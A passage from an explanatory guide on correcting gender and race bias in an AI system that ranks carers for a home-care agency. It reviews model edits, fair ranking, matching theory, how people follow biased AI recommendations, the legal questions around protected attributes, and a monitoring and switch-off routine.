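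The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

An agency can make such an edit only if it can access the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. The study also covered only two racial groups, Black and white, and two genders, men and women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, so an agency that corrected only for race and gender bias could miss a bias against disabled people.

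Changing a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the information either. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of steering Llama 2 from one gender towards the other. A separate classifier could identify the original gender 78% of the time before the edit and 89–99% after the common methods. The paper's own method reduced the figure to 63%, but made people's professions harder to identify. These edits had a different aim from Karvonen and Marks's, but the results are a good reason to test decisions after any edit.

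A fixed correction can also go out of date. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models switched from preferring white names to preferring Black names, so a bonus that offset the old preference would have strengthened the new one.

### Changing the order of the list

A fair-ranking algorithm reorders candidates without changing their scores. Det-Greedy, which LinkedIn has tested, fills the list from the top with the highest-scoring candidates but keeps each group's share between a minimum and a maximum. If the minimum for men were 20%, a list of five would have to include at least one man, but he could be fifth, and a coordinator who sees only the first three names would not see him. The home-care agency would have to balance the top places over many requests instead of within each list.

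Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether a fair order changes whom people hire. They asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten workers for each of three jobs. The workers' details came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. The table shows women's share of first choices:

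| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The fair order helped in every job, but a random order produced half to two-thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit came from no longer listing women near the bottom. Women's share of all four choices rose less, by 2.5 to 5.2 points.

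The fair ranking helped women less when they had completed far fewer tasks than the men on the list. It also couldn't remove employers' own preferences. After adjustment for qualifications and position in the list, participants were less likely to choose women for moving than for event staffing. Some deliberately discriminated in one job and made up for it in another. No real job depended on their choices, so actual employers might behave differently.

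#### What matching theory adds

Men could receive 20% of an agency's placements and still get mostly night shifts. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar problem, in which candidates rank several institutions and a biased evaluation lowers one group's scores. Reserving a proportional share of all places for that group doesn't ensure that its members get their first choice as often as others do, but reserving a share at each institution nearly does.

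In simulations using results from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, members of the disadvantaged group got their first choice at least 0.9 times as often as the other group when places were reserved at each institution, but at most 0.5 times as often when only an overall share was reserved. The proof assumes that true ability is distributed equally in both groups. An agency could apply the idea by checking men's share of each kind of shift.

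A second evaluation may not help if it has the same bias. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (Kumar and Vishnoi, 2025) models two institutions that judge candidates by partly different criteria. Suppose two groups are the same size, each institution has room for a quarter of all candidates, everyone prefers the first institution, and both institutions lower one group's scores by 10%. By the paper's equations, that group's selection rate is 90% of the other's if both institutions use the same score, but 81% if the second uses an unrelated one. Separate evaluations create two strict cut-offs, and a strict cut-off excludes more of a group whose scores are too low.

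### What people do with the recommendations

Human review is the usual safeguard against a biased system. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey which found that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well this works. According to the University of Washington (2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs. Without AI or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. They followed the AI's preferences when it was moderately biased, and chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time when it was severely biased.

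Professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues relied on the AI much less, but it still changed the result. The team asked 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

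Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Jobindex's recruiters, by contrast, contacted a fairer mix of candidates than its system recommended. An agency can't assume that its coordinators will do the same, or even that they will follow a corrected list. Suppose the home-care agency's new model recommends men in 300 of 1,500 no-request cases, which matches their share. Coordinators accept 60% of the recommended men and replace the rest with women, but never replace a woman with a man. Although the list is fair, men then get only 180 placements, and the selection-rate ratio is about 0.55.

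Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A workable rule is that coordinators may override it only because of a fact missing from the file, such as a carer's allergy to the client's cat, and must write that fact down before they book someone else. A judgement that a carer "wouldn't fit in" doesn't qualify. Writing down the fact takes about a minute per override and improves the records for the next audit.

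#### Showing the name and photo last

Screen layout may matter too. Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, ran a simulated dating site with 1,907 participants and focused on those who said race hadn't been important to their choices. They compared these participants' responses to white and Black profiles with the same match score. A pair counted as 1 if the participant liked only the white profile, −1 if they liked only the Black one, and 0 otherwise.

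The average was 0.043 when the photo came first, as on most dating apps, and 0.012 when the name and photo came after the person's answers to questions. The effect was small, and the improvement didn't appear in a version that also asked people to reconsider each choice after seeing the match score. Still, a care agency could cheaply show coordinators a carer's certificates, hours and distance first, and compare placements before and after the change. Making the change for a random half of requests and comparing them with the other half would be a better test.

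### Should the agency use protected attributes to correct the model?

Reweighting and fair ranking require someone to know each carer's gender or race. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang traces the dispute over using this information to two principles in US discrimination law. Under anti-classification, treating people differently by race or sex is discriminatory, while under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this means considering people's group membership.

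Xiang warned in 2021 that the law might permit biased algorithms and prohibit the methods that correct them. In 2019 the US housing department proposed shielding models from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies, but it dropped this protection from the final rule.

Leaving the attributes out has practical advantages. An outsider can easily check that a column is missing, and an agency can't leak data it never collected. But a model can still be biased without the column, as the home-care example shows. Xiang also notes that fear of liability discourages companies from collecting the data they need to find a bias.

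Xiang proposes focusing on causes. US law generally prohibits decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, so Xiang argues that using race to cancel the effect of race on the data should be acceptable. This is a claim about what courts ought to allow, and an agency shouldn't treat it as settled law.

The legal risk probably depends on when the agency uses the attribute. If a ranking rule moves a woman from third place to fourth to meet a set share of men, she loses the place because of her sex. Reweighting uses gender only during training, and the finished model gives a man and a woman with the same profile the same score. Someone could still object that the training weights depended on sex, but the agency would be in a stronger position. It should try reweighting first and get legal advice before setting shares for the list.

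### A monitoring routine

None of these remedies is permanent, because staff, clients and software change. The agency should use its saved lists and the coordinators' decisions to check these figures:

| Figure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's rates of reaching the top three and of being placed, in no-request cases | Monthly, and for the past 12 months | Investigate a gap of two standard deviations and stop the ranking at three |
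| Share of recommended men and women whom coordinators replace, with reasons | Monthly | Investigate if the shares differ clearly or reasons are missing |
| Paired-profile test | Before every change to the model, prompt or weights, and monthly if the vendor doesn't announce changes | Don't release a version whose results favour one gender |
| Requests for a female carer, by the employee who entered them | Every three months | Phone the clients if one employee enters far more than others |
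| Length of placements and client ratings, by group | Every six months | Check for biased ratings or harder assignments |

The agency should run the same checks for race and for combinations of race and gender where it has enough cases.

The agency needs the 12-month figures because a month is too short to reveal a moderate bias. Suppose it handles 125 no-request cases a month, with one man among five equally suitable carers each time. Men should get about 25 placements, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If coordinators went back to choosing men 8% of the time, men would get about 10, and the agency would probably notice within a month or two. If men's selection rate were 0.8 times women's, men would get about 21, which looks like ordinary variation. Over a year, they would get 250 instead of 300, a gap of about 3.2 times the yearly standard deviation.

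One named person should be able to switch off the ranking the same day without asking permission. That person shouldn't manage the coordinators or the vendor's contract, because either job would give them a reason to wait. While the ranking is off, coordinators would work from a randomly ordered list of eligible carers, which takes longer but doesn't put the same people last every time. Before the ranking is switched back on, a second person should confirm that the cause is known and that the corrected version passes the paired-profile test on new cases.
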